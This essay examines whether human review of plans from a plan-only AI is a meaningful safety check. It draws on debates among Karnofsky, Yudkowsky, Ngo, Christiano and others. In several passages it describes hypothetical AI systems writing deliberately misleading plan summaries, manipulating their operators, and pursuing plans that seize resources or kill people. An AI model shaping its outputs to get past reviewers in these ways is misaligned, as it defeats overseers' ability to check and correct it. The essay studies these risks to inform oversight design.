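# Plan-Only AI and Human Review: Is Checking a Plan Before It Is Carried Out a Real Safety Check?

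## What is a plan-only AI, and what is human review meant to catch?

A plan-only AI writes plans or designs for people to read and has no means of carrying them out itself. Someone asks it how to reach a goal, and a person decides whether to act on the answer. This is one of the older proposals for getting the benefit of a very capable AI without giving it control, and it is appealing because a plan does very little unless someone carries it out. The arrangement depends heavily on the person who reviews the plan. If that person cannot tell a harmful plan from a harmless one, the review does little more than slow things down.

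The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. That year he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long critique of an AI safety research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that works as a tool and one that acts as an agent. A reader of the forum LessWrong reposted this objection separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and thought the objection was mistaken, but he admitted that the institute had not yet answered it clearly in writing. Karnofsky printed that admission above the critique.

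### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, or change a setting and ask again. Karnofsky pointed out that the program already plans routes far better than he does, and that it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

Karnofsky generalised this to say that every system of this sort first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it holds. An agent then executes that action, while a tool AI displays it, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that also score well. He thought programmers could separate the calculating from the executing in practically all existing software. For example, Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,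 spoke its answers aloud on television, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates on a screen with a score beside each.

A year earlier he had written the idea out as a short program, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. The exchange appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. In simplified form the program runs:

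```
score = build_score(what the user asked for)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. Karnofsky supposed that this function would work out what the user wants about as well as a human listener could. The loop goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each one, `predict` estimates what would happen, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process, and the next line scores that outcome. The program keeps the action with the best score so far. The last line shows the user the best action on something like the Google Maps screen, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

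Karnofsky thought only `predict` would have to do anything that humans and computers couldn't already do, and he imagined it predicting the way humans do, but on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named `predict`, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

Changing the last line from `report(best)` to `execute(best)` turns the same program into an agent, an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out to reach a goal. The whole safety case depends on the program reporting its plan instead of executing it.

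Karnofsky preferred the display version mainly because nothing in its design would lead it to deceive the user. The program ranks actions by their predicted results, without considering how the user will respond to what it displays. It might misunderstand the question and rank a bad action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to make that action look better than it was. He also expected users to be able to inspect its reasoning, including its predictions and the runners-up. And the user can always discard the result, which on Google Maps takes a few seconds.

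He thought such a machine would be safe with a well-meaning user, especially one willing to accept checks from other people. But in the emails he called it "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about the machine itself. Human review also depends on the reviewer meaning well. A reviewer who wants the harm will approve the plan that causes it, however skilled they are at reading plans.

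### The older idea of an oracle

Question-answering AIs, usually called oracles, were a familiar topic by 2012. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An early message to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: Passive AI*, gives the hypothetical example of asking such a machine for the most accurate answer it could find within five seconds, as a ten-page printout. The attraction was that people could learn what would happen if they took various actions before they launched anything more ambitious. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even in this narrow design.

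Karnofsky knew some of this work and thought it missed his point. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents confined by their makers or agents with a carefully built goal of answering questions helpfully. His tool AI had no overall goal to contain or get right. The closest reply he could find was *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute. Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a very small fraction of all possible answers and only a powerful search will find them. Karnofsky found the passage vague. He thought it did not explain why a powerful search could not run the way ordinary software does, and he considered the question still open. Yudkowsky replied to him later in 2012.

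The two ideas are hard to tell apart for someone reading the output, because a question goes in and text comes out whether or not the system has a goal. Karnofsky himself had told Tallinn in 2011 that he thought of his design as a form of oracle. So it is simplest to treat a plan-only AI as an oracle that someone asks "how do I achieve X?", and to keep "tool AI" for Karnofsky's specific design, with its calculation and its display. What happens inside the system still matters, because it affects which faults a reader should expect.

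The reviewer is the person or group who reads a plan and approves or rejects it. The report is the AI's account of the plan and its expected consequences. On Google Maps, the route is the plan, and "forty minutes, light traffic" is the report.

### What the restriction secures by itself

Taking away an AI's ability to act helps even when the reviewer is careless. It creates a delay, because nothing happens until somebody has read the plan and begun work. The plan is also a written record that other people can read before the work starts and compare with events afterwards. And because people carry out every step, they can notice trouble halfway and stop.

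Stuart Armstrong (2012), criticising Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, illustrated that last advantage with a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could simply start carrying it out. People working from a list would refuse, and if someone had disguised the steps, they would grow suspicious after a death or two and stop. This protects against harm that appears early enough, but not against a plan whose damage comes all at once at the end.

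It is less clear how much of this survives in practice. Delay costs money, and Tallinn predicted that rival groups with such machines would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but did not think it very relevant. He also suggested that where a tool AI needed more data, its operators could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described a similar reduction in human checks in his own job. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. He needed long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without the program making a mess, and he still got surprises.

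The people who carry out a plan may also have very little to do. Armstrong expected an efficient plan to consist of instructions like funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or, most likely of all, typing a certain sequence of commands. If the plan is a computer program, the human only has to start it. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection joked that a tool AI with the goal of peace on earth would print "press Enter for achieving peace", and that two years later there would be nothing left but crickets. Karnofsky had conceded to Tallinn that his machine could *suggest* building another AI, even though it could not build one.

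The restriction gives a person the decision and time to make it, but no information about what the plan would do. This hardly matters with Google Maps, because the driver knows the destination, can see the road, and loses only a few minutes if the route is bad. Another commenter on the 2012 critique argued that driving directions are probably fine, but that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding why. The commenter warned that those people could then unknowingly help carry out a clever scheme to take over the world. A superhuman plan is one that works because of facts or reasoning that no human reviewer has, and it is the hard case for the rest of this report.

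The promise of open reasoning is also weaker here, because no reviewer could repeat the calculation. Karnofsky's own pseudocode uses more data than any human can process and compares more actions than anyone could read about. The reviewer sees only what `report` displays. Armstrong concluded that people judging rival plans would depend on the machine's skill at summarising, and that the summary was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

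One reader of Armstrong's post objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine. The reader thought Karnofsky probably meant a transparent and less powerful one, whose chains of inference people could inspect, perhaps with the help of simpler monitoring systems. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky, and the proposal does hold up for modest machines. But limiting it to them gives up some of the power that made it attractive, unless the monitors also let people inspect more powerful machines.

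### Three ways to miss a harmful plan

Suppose the government of a dry province asks a plan-only AI how to end its water shortage, and receives a design for a dam, a canal network and the software to run them. The reviewer approves the design, and the result is a disaster. This could have happened in at least three ways, and each requires something different from the reviewer.

The AI may have made an honest error. Its data on the local rock were wrong, so `predict` returned a sound dam, and the AI reported that prediction accurately, but the dam fails. Questioning the AI further would probably not have helped, because the danger appeared nowhere in its calculations. A geologist might have found it by drilling into the rock. Karnofsky allowed for mistakes of this general kind, including the case where the program misunderstands the request and so scores the options badly.

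Or the plan may have worked as promised but had a harmful side effect that nobody asked about. For example, the province gets its water, but wells dry up across the border. `predict` may have forecast all of this correctly, but the user asked only about the shortage, the score gave no weight to the neighbours, and the report left them out. Tallinn raised a similar worry, citing an essay on how much people leave out when they state a wish. Karnofsky replied that the problem applied to an AI built to bring about an outcome, whereas his was built to report. He said a user who saw something unwelcome could add a constraint and run it again.

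That reply works for Google Maps, where a user who dislikes a road can see it on the screen. It works only if the reviewer is shown the damage. A large plan has thousands of consequences, and a readable report has to leave out nearly all of them. Armstrong wanted a summary to be reasonably accurate without a load of irrelevant information, but somebody or something has to decide that the neighbours' wells are relevant. If the report omits the wells, the reviewer has to think of them unprompted. Once the reviewer does, asking the AI about them directly may be enough.

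The remaining possibility is a deliberately misleading plan. For example, the control software might do something other than manage the canals, which the report describes as leak detection. "Deliberately" here means that the wording or design takes the form it does because of its effect on the reviewer's decision, at the expense of accuracy. It need not imply anything like human malice. Armstrong's example was a machine that picks its summaries by whether people in the future will agree that they were good. Such a machine might summarize a plan to kill everyone as "cure all humans", provided the plan also left nobody in a position to disagree. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect misleading plans of this kind from a program that merely displays its calculations, but Armstrong thought that plans could be shaped to look good even if the machine had no preferences of its own.

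A misleading plan is the worst of these for a reviewer, because the AI's answers to questions about it may be misleading too. A reviewer who suspects an oversight can ask the AI about it, but one who suspects deception needs evidence that the AI did not supply.

### What makes a check meaningful

Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so review should not be expected to catch everything. A more useful standard is that review is a meaningful check if approved plans are substantially less likely to be harmful than the full set of plans submitted for review. A plan is "harmful" here if the reviewer would have rejected it knowing what it would really do.

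If 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful and nobody reviews them, 1% of the plans carried out are harmful. If several reviewers each read all 1,000 plans and wrongly reject 10% of the 990 harmless ones, each approves 891 harmless plans. The reviewers differ only in their decisions on the 10 harmful ones.

| Reviewer | Harmless plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Harmful share of approved plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
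| Catches 9 of the 10 harmful plans | 891 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Rejects harmful plans at the same 10% rate as harmless ones | 891 | 9 | 1% |
| Passes all 10, because they look good | 891 | 10 | about 1.1% |

The reviewer who catches nine harmful plans cuts the risk that an approved plan is harmful to about a ninth of what it was before review. The reviewer who rejects harmful and harmless plans at the same rate turns down a hundred plans but leaves that risk unchanged. The reviewer in the last row rejects some harmless plans and none of the harmful ones, which makes the risk slightly higher than it was before review.

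A short formula covers all of these cases. Let *c* be the share of harmful plans that the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of harmless plans that the reviewer rejects. Then

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before review × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

Before review, the odds that a plan is harmful are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. With *c* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the multiplier is 0.1/0.9, and the odds fall to 1 to 891. Approval is reassuring only if *c* is larger than *f*, and how reassuring it is depends on the size of the gap. Rejecting more plans does not by itself reduce the share of approved plans that are harmful. A reviewer who rejects half of all plans at random will approve 495 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones, so the harmful share is still 1%. Fewer harmful plans go ahead, but only because fewer plans do.

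Even the good reviewer lets one harmful plan through, which may be too many if the harm is large and irreversible. The average can also hide a kind of harmful plan that the reviewer always misses. Suppose that six of the ten harmful plans contain honest errors, three have side effects that nobody asked about, and one is misleading. A reviewer who catches every error and side effect but never detects deception scores nine out of ten. If later systems produce more misleading plans and fewer errors, that reviewer will miss a larger share of harmful plans than the score suggests.

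An organisation also couldn't tell from its records which reviewer it has. The three in the table approve 892, 900 and 901 plans out of 1,000, so their logs look nearly the same, and each contains enough rejections to suggest that someone is reading the plans. To measure *c*, someone has to know which plans were harmful, either by planting known harmful ones among the rest or by waiting to see what the approved ones do. Waiting is a poor option when the harm is irreversible. Planted plans work well enough for harms that people already know how to construct, but Armstrong had a related doubt about training an AI's summaries on toy problems, because success there does not guarantee accuracy on plans that would affect humanity's whole future.

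## Does the danger lie in the plan or in the machine that carries it out?

The value of a review depends partly on how likely a plan is to be harmful before anyone reads it. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the odds of harm were 1 to 99. Several researchers think harm would be far more likely with a very ambitious goal, because almost any plan that achieved it would also do terrible damage. If they are right, taking away an AI's ability to act removes only a small part of the danger, because the hard and dangerous part is searching for a plan that succeeds, and a plan-only AI still does all of that searching.

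### Ngo's hypothetical planner

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated this with Yudkowsky in written conversations in September 2021. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated. Ngo hoped that early AI systems would be able to do important research before they became any good at seizing power. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for humans to look at.

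Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write down. Suppose a superintelligence designs microscopic machines that a laboratory can build from DNA. He could not see how having people read the DNA sequence and retype it into an email would be safer than letting the AI send it to the laboratory directly.

In reply, Ngo distinguished two kinds of system. A hypothetical planner takes a description of a situation, which need not be real, and a goal, and outputs a plan that would lead from one to the other. An agent tries to reach goals in its own situation, and it chooses all its actions, including what it says, for what they will achieve. Both reason about consequences, but only the agent uses that reasoning to pursue a goal. People in this debate call such reasoning "consequentialist", meaning that it chooses actions for their results, and are not referring to the moral theory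 of the same name.

Ngo compared the planner to the visual cortex, which recognises objects without trying to bring anything about, and asked why a planning system couldn't be just as indifferent about which plans it outputs. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time to a chosen outcome, whatever produced it. He imagined a broken time machine that has no mind but emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. He thought it would be at least as dangerous as an AI that wanted paperclips.

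Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo's planner was a coherent idea. But he argued that if someone described the actual world to it as the hypothetical situation, it would produce plans for the actual world without any internal changes. Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous machine. Karnofsky's safety case had depended on that line, the choice between `report(best)` and `execute(best)`, and Yudkowsky thought the difference was far too small to provide much safety.

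One reader on LessWrong found this argument shallow. A loaded gun is also one trigger pull away from killing someone, but a person who understands guns can explain which operations are deadly and why. The complaint is fair, because we can't infer what the plan-only version would do from the fact that a dangerous program is a small change away. Yudkowsky's side needs a claim about the plans themselves.

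### The claim about successful plans

Raemon's LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, another participant in these debates. Wentworth asks Raemon to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost any difficult task, and most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values. This is true before any agent has chosen or done anything. If someone asks an oracle for a cancer cure, it will probably return one of the unfriendly plans, even if it is honest and people understand fairly well how it works.

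Raemon imagines a researcher who intends to inspect the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. He doubts the researcher could identify them, and he expects the researcher would have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Wentworth agrees. He thinks reasonable plans are far rarer than people assume when they picture an oracle that offers 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable.

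Rob Bensinger gave the starkest version of the claim that the danger lies in the plan in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by MIRI in April 2023. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve an ambitious goal such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software). He claims that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone. He argues that achieving such a hard goal usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. Human bodies, and the food, air and water that people need, are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.

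The claim can be written as a fraction. Let *S* be the set of plans that would achieve the goal, and *L* the plans in *S* whose results people could live with. Let *w*(*p*) be the probability that some process draws plan *p*. Then

share of acceptable plans = (sum of *w* over *L*) / (sum of *w* over *S*)

The claim is that this share is tiny when the goal is ambitious enough. Wentworth reasons that human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them needs extra detail. A common way to weight plans by length is to halve the probability for every extra bit. If the detail takes *k* bits, the careful plan has 2^−*k* times the probability of the careless one. Ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely, and 33 bits almost nine billion times less likely.

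This assumes that the careless plan is the short one. A commenter on Bensinger's post saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate when the only condition is that the plan succeeds. Seizing a country's industry takes many steps, which make a plan longer and therefore less likely. Having resources to spare doesn't help a plan meet the condition either, because a plan that barely succeeds counts as much as one that succeeds easily.

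The best answer to this appears in a comment on Raemon's post. Almost any problem has a very short plan, which is to build a powerful goal-seeking AI and give it the problem. A plan that directly takes the steps this AI would take should also exist, but it may be enormously longer. The commenter suggested that the "hard problems" may be exactly those where doing without the goal-seeking AI adds the most length. This makes the claim more plausible and gives a reviewer something definite to look for, an instruction to build another AI.

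### How the plans are drawn

What "most plans" do depends on how the plans are sampled, and a lot depends on the kind of output the system produces. One commenter on Raemon's post compared two ways of curing cancer. If the output is a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture of tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure would technically count as a solution. But it would need a huge number of coordinated parts, and a bad answer is much more likely to be one that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the output is a program to run on a server, the program needs a good deal of power just to reach any patients, and taking more power is then a much smaller step.

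A plan-only AI is closer to the second case. It outputs only text, but the text can contain instructions for anything people can do. Its makers could remove much of the danger by restricting it to chemical formulas, but it would then be useful only for chemistry.

Training also matters, because a system that learned from human writing does not draw uniformly from everything anyone could write. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this point in reply to Bensinger. He said that one can describe any method of producing plans as random sampling with some set of weights, so anyone making the argument has to specify the weights and explain how they differ from a human planner's. He also thought that training on human data makes a network's tendencies at least somewhat human-like. Another commenter proposed asking an AI how a person would probably pursue the goal and following that plan, since the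 plans people would use are a very different set from all the plans that would work.

Bensinger admits that random sampling is not a very good approximation of machine learning, but he still thinks current methods are on track to produce plans closer to random ones than to those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A system can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model does not have to resemble a cloud. The usual reasons for trusting a powerful-looking plan are that it is actually fairly weak or that it comes from a human brain, and he expects neither to hold for long.

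An example with invented numbers illustrates where the two sides differ. Suppose that 99% of the plans a system generates are human-like and 1% are strange, and that people keep only the plans that would succeed.

| | Familiar goal | Very hard goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like plans that succeed | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strange plans that succeed | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| Human-like share of the successful plans | 99% | about 9% |

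The human training data protect the user on the familiar goal but much less on the very hard one, because human-like plans hardly ever achieve the hard goal and most successes come from the few strange plans. This argument assumes that strange plans succeed more often than human-like ones, and no one in the debate reports measuring either rate. A strange plan may also be harmless. But people use a superhuman planner because ordinary human plans have failed, so its human training is least reassuring on the goals for which they most want its help.

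### Does it matter how rare the good plans are?

Another commenter on Raemon's post asked why it should matter whether good plans make up 1% of all plans or 0.00000001%, since anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can search for the good ones. Picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, and picking out one in ten billion takes about 33, but the commenter saw both as the same kind of problem. To guide the search, people could train a network to imitate their judgments of plans.

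A sceptic replied that a person might need ten hours to think through one plan. If only one plan in a hundred million were good, finding it would take about 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that reviewers could also compare two bad plans or mark the part of a plan that is wrong, so the search could improve long before it found a good one. The sceptic was not persuaded that this works for hard problems in general, because it is much easier to tell that a self-driving car has crashed than to build one that doesn't crash.

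The reviewer's mistakes are a bigger problem than the time it takes to read the plans. A third commenter imagined a check that wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, the approved plans include 10,000 good ones for each harmful one. But if harmful plans outnumber good ones by 10^50 to 1, the same check approves 10^44 harmful plans for each good one.

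Repeating the check could fix even that. If the mistakes were independent, nine such checks in a row would miss only one harmful plan in 10^54, and the approved plans would again include 10,000 good ones for each harmful one. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, as the third commenter pointed out. Reviewers who all lack the same fact will all pass the same plan, and when a plan is superhuman, every reviewer lacks such a fact. So the rarity of good plans matters a great deal unless the reviewers can add checks that fail for different reasons. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and claims that people cannot check any output powerful enough to matter.

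### The chess counterexample

Ngo replied to Raemon's post that replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" leaves the argument's structure unchanged but makes its conclusion false. Chess programs search very powerfully and beat grandmasters without hurting anyone. Ngo then listed harder tasks, including writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He was willing to concede that the conclusion holds for taking over the galaxy. But since the argument is the same for every task on the list, it cannot show which of them are dangerous.

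Several people replied that a chess program is safe because it considers only positions on a board, and because its programmers can define winning exactly. An AI that knew about the rest of the world would have other options. One commenter imagined an oracle advising a player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the oracle knows about his affair, and tries to lose without making it obvious. Another commenter thought the danger depended on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but involves little of the outside world, whereas running a company means dealing with competitors, customers and governments.

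Ngo agreed that a powerful enough agent might misbehave on almost any task, but he thought we could infer little from this about the *first* AI able to do a given task. Evolution shaped humans to pursue goals and gain power much more than to think abstractly, which is why machines beat them easily at chess. An AI could be better at abstract thought than at pursuing goals and gaining power. He also asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

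Nobody gave him a precise answer, and Yudkowsky had already said in the dialogue that he did not have a simple one. Yudkowsky thought the skills come together by default. Someone could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, but the first AI produced by training that can drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too. He likewise expected the first AI able to design advanced nanotechnology to be good at understanding and manipulating people, unless its makers did difficult extra work to prevent it.

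Soares drew a different lesson from chess. He argued that even in chess, no program can print all its moves before the game, because there are too many possible replies, so it has to look at each new position. Some commenters tested this by asking whether a superhumanly good book could teach a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One of them followed an opening in which most of Black's moves are the usual replies. The chance that the game would still be on that line after six moves was only about 20%, and a typical game lasts about thirty moves. The commenter who had defended the idea of steering Carlsen along a prepared line then abandoned it.

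Soares expected this difficulty to be worse for plans in the real world. An oracle might find no plan, or run out of time and memory. It might offer a plan that involves running another reasoning system as events unfold, in which case safety depends on that system. Or it might ask for constant observations and give only the next step, which people probably would not understand.

This is a serious problem for human review, because the person who approves such a plan approves a machine without seeing any of its later decisions. In the water example, the machine could be canal software that decides for itself what to do in a drought. Asking for one step at a time lets the reviewer check each step, but without seeing the rest of the plan. Soares did not think every useful goal had this problem. Curing cancer, for example, might need only a huge amount of fast trial and error.

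### Is printing a plan an action?

All of this could be true of an AI that never thinks about who will read its plan. The reader who brought up the loaded gun also defended separating planning from execution, using an example about paperclips. Someone asks an AI for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and the plan begins with "manipulate the human operator". The person stops reading and does not carry out the plan.

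Another LessWrong user thought this could not happen with a competent AI. The AI would foresee if reading the first step would make a plan fail and would not suggest that plan, so the person would not stop at any plan it did suggest. Printing a plan already affects the world, so on this view its readers are the first equipment the AI uses.

The defender replied that this confuses two ways of scoring a plan:

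- *score if followed* = how many paperclips there would be if people carried out the plan
- *score if shown* = how many paperclips there would be if people read the plan and then did whatever they chose

Karnofsky's program uses the first score, which does not reward hiding a plan's flaws. With the second score, the search will favour plans that people accept, because a rejected plan produces no paperclips. It will also favour misleading plans whenever they work better.

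The critic conceded that the two scores differ for a newly built planner, but only very briefly. In the critic's view, once people see manipulative plans, they will correct the AI for producing them, which brings the reader's reaction back into the scoring. The defender did not think this was obviously inevitable. It depends on how people train the system, and training on approval is an obvious way for it to happen.

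Even if the plans are equally destructive, a reviewer will mostly need to look for errors and side effects under the first score, while the second can produce misleading plans. The first score is not completely safe either, because the plan has to work in a world that includes people. A plan that takes ten years and depends on their cooperation may include steps to stop them from changing their minds.

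### What each side concedes

In the conversation, Yudkowsky conceded that Ngo's hypothetical planner, if someone could build it, might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Ngo later summarized this view as "slightly safer" and added that people would probably overestimate the difference. Yudkowsky doubted that ordinary training would produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations. He also warned that an output able to kill or corrupt its operators in a hypothetical situation might do the same in a real one. But he insisted that he was describing what happens by default, and did not regard a safe design as impossible.

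Ngo accepted that the cooperative and manipulative parts of a plan are not different in kind and that nobody can cleanly separate them. He hoped instead to change the proportions, so that a system spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI is designing nanotechnology, even 1% of its thinking is lethal if it goes into how to kill the operators. Ngo also agreed that for extremely advanced systems, people can say little about how the work gets done and have to reason mainly from the task, but his hopes were for the earliest systems that outperform humans at planning and research.

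Bensinger thinks some plans for very ambitious goals would be safe, but the vast majority would not. Soares compared a working plan to a laser because all the plan's parts have to push in the same direction, but he noted that the mathematics behind this idea does not determine which direction. He thought the real disagreement was over whether people could get enough useful work from systems that never make such focused plans. He doubted they could, but admitted that the language models of the time had already surprised him.

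AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at its task without understanding people at all. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanotechnology needed no fundamentally different kind of thinking, people could perhaps do it safely with a later version of AlphaFold. He did not expect this to be true, but he counted it among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance.

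## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Yudkowsky claims that people cannot check any output powerful enough to matter. Other researchers find this implausible, because people routinely judge work they could not have done themselves. The difficulty depends heavily on what the reviewer has to establish, since it is often much easier to show that a plan will achieve its stated goal than to show that it won't also do something terrible.

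### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which MIRI has published on its website. Points 28 to 30 amount to three premises and two conclusions:

1. The AI is smarter than its reviewers in the domain where they use it, so it examines options that they do not think of.
2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands.
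3. If people could not have made a plan themselves, it relies on something they did not know. At the very least, they did not know that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want.
4. So people cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan.
5. So no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use only because people have checked it.

Yudkowsky uses "save the world" to mean carrying out a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He thinks someone will have to use a powerful AI to do this. He accepts that people can check some of what an AI produces, but he thinks those outputs are too weak for a pivotal act.

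To support the argument, Yudkowsky imagines a malicious person, exactly as clever as the reviewer, who is trying to fool the reviewer. The reviewer could not guarantee to foresee every effect of that person's plans. He concludes that an AI whose plans people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that domain. This is persuasive for misleading plans, since people do defraud others who are just as clever. It is less persuasive for honest errors, because nobody has chosen the flaw to be hard to see.

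The argument is weakest where it moves from "all the results" to the final conclusion. People can't foresee all the results of an ordinary human plan either. A reviewer only needs to know that none of the results is terrible, and may be able to learn this without predicting all of them. In Yudkowsky's own example, people in the thirteenth century who were shown the design for an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they don't know. But they could build one and feel that the air is cold.

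That trial would show that the machine cools a room, but it would not reveal effects they never thought to look for. Twentieth-century engineers understood refrigeration very well, yet they used chlorofluorocarbons for about forty years before chemists worked out that these gases would damage the ozone layer.

### Why checking often looks easier

The best-known reply is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in almost every area of research and development. He gave little argument for this at the time, but later offered everyday examples: reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program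 is useful to them without being able to write it.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives similar cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a user can quickly see whether the site works. The sudoku is the cleaner example because its rules cover everything that matters about the grid, whereas a user who sees that photos load still doesn't know whether the site leaks passwords.

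Wentworth thinks intuitions like Christiano's come partly from a biased sample. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But problems in this class are already selected for being easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop running. Such programs are easy to write, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

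Christiano answered that a reviewer does not have to accept whatever they are given. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches, can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Another participant suggested the example of a number that is the product of two primes. Such a number is easy to make by multiplying but hard to recognise by looking at it. But if the maker also has to hand over the two primes, the reviewer can check the number with a little arithmetic.

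Reviewers of a plan-only AI can apply a useful rule: demand the reasons along with the plan, and reject any plan whose reasons they cannot follow. This also weakens Yudkowsky's third premise, because people who lack a fact before reading a plan can sometimes learn it from the plan and test it themselves. But they will also reject good plans whose reasons are too long or too strange to learn.

### How much does the reviewer have to catch?

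Wentworth mainly worries about an adversary, who will look for plans that seem obviously fine but are not. He pointed out that peer reviewers can do their job only because nobody expects them to catch everything. He thought almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thought people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud in order to delegate work to an AI.

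Christiano and Yudkowsky are using different standards, and the difference grows with the number of harmful plans. A reviewer who catches 99% of harmful plans is a very meaningful check by the earlier definition. But if 100 harmful plans arrive over the years, and the chance of missing each one is independent, the probability of catching them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Catching 99% is excellent if mistakes are serious but survivable, so Christiano's standard fits most of the work people would want from a plan-only AI. Yudkowsky is talking about cases where a single mistake is fatal, and that catch rate is terrible for them.

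Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He argued that even ordinary consumer products have flaws their buyers don't notice. One critic objected that he had changed the claim, since checking a refrigerator can be hard and still be easier than building a better one. Hardly anyone who misses a refrigerator's faults could have built one without them. This is correct, but knowing that a dam is easier to check than to design doesn't help a reviewer who can do neither.

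### What 20 additions can establish

A delivery route illustrates what a check establishes. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities and return to the start. There are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16, if direction and starting city don't matter. A computer that measured a billion routes every second would need almost two years to try them all. But if a planner proposes one route and gives its length as 1,900 kilometres, anyone with a table of distances can confirm that length with about 20 additions.

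Adding up the distances along a route does not show that no shorter route exists. To show that, someone has to rule out every other order of visiting the cities. Some methods do this without listing every order, and a modern computer can easily handle 20 cities, but the computer is then doing its own search.

Adding up the distances also doesn't show that driving the route will harm nobody, and neither would a proof that the route is the shortest possible. A table of distances doesn't show weak bridges or school gates, so no arithmetic on the table will reveal them.

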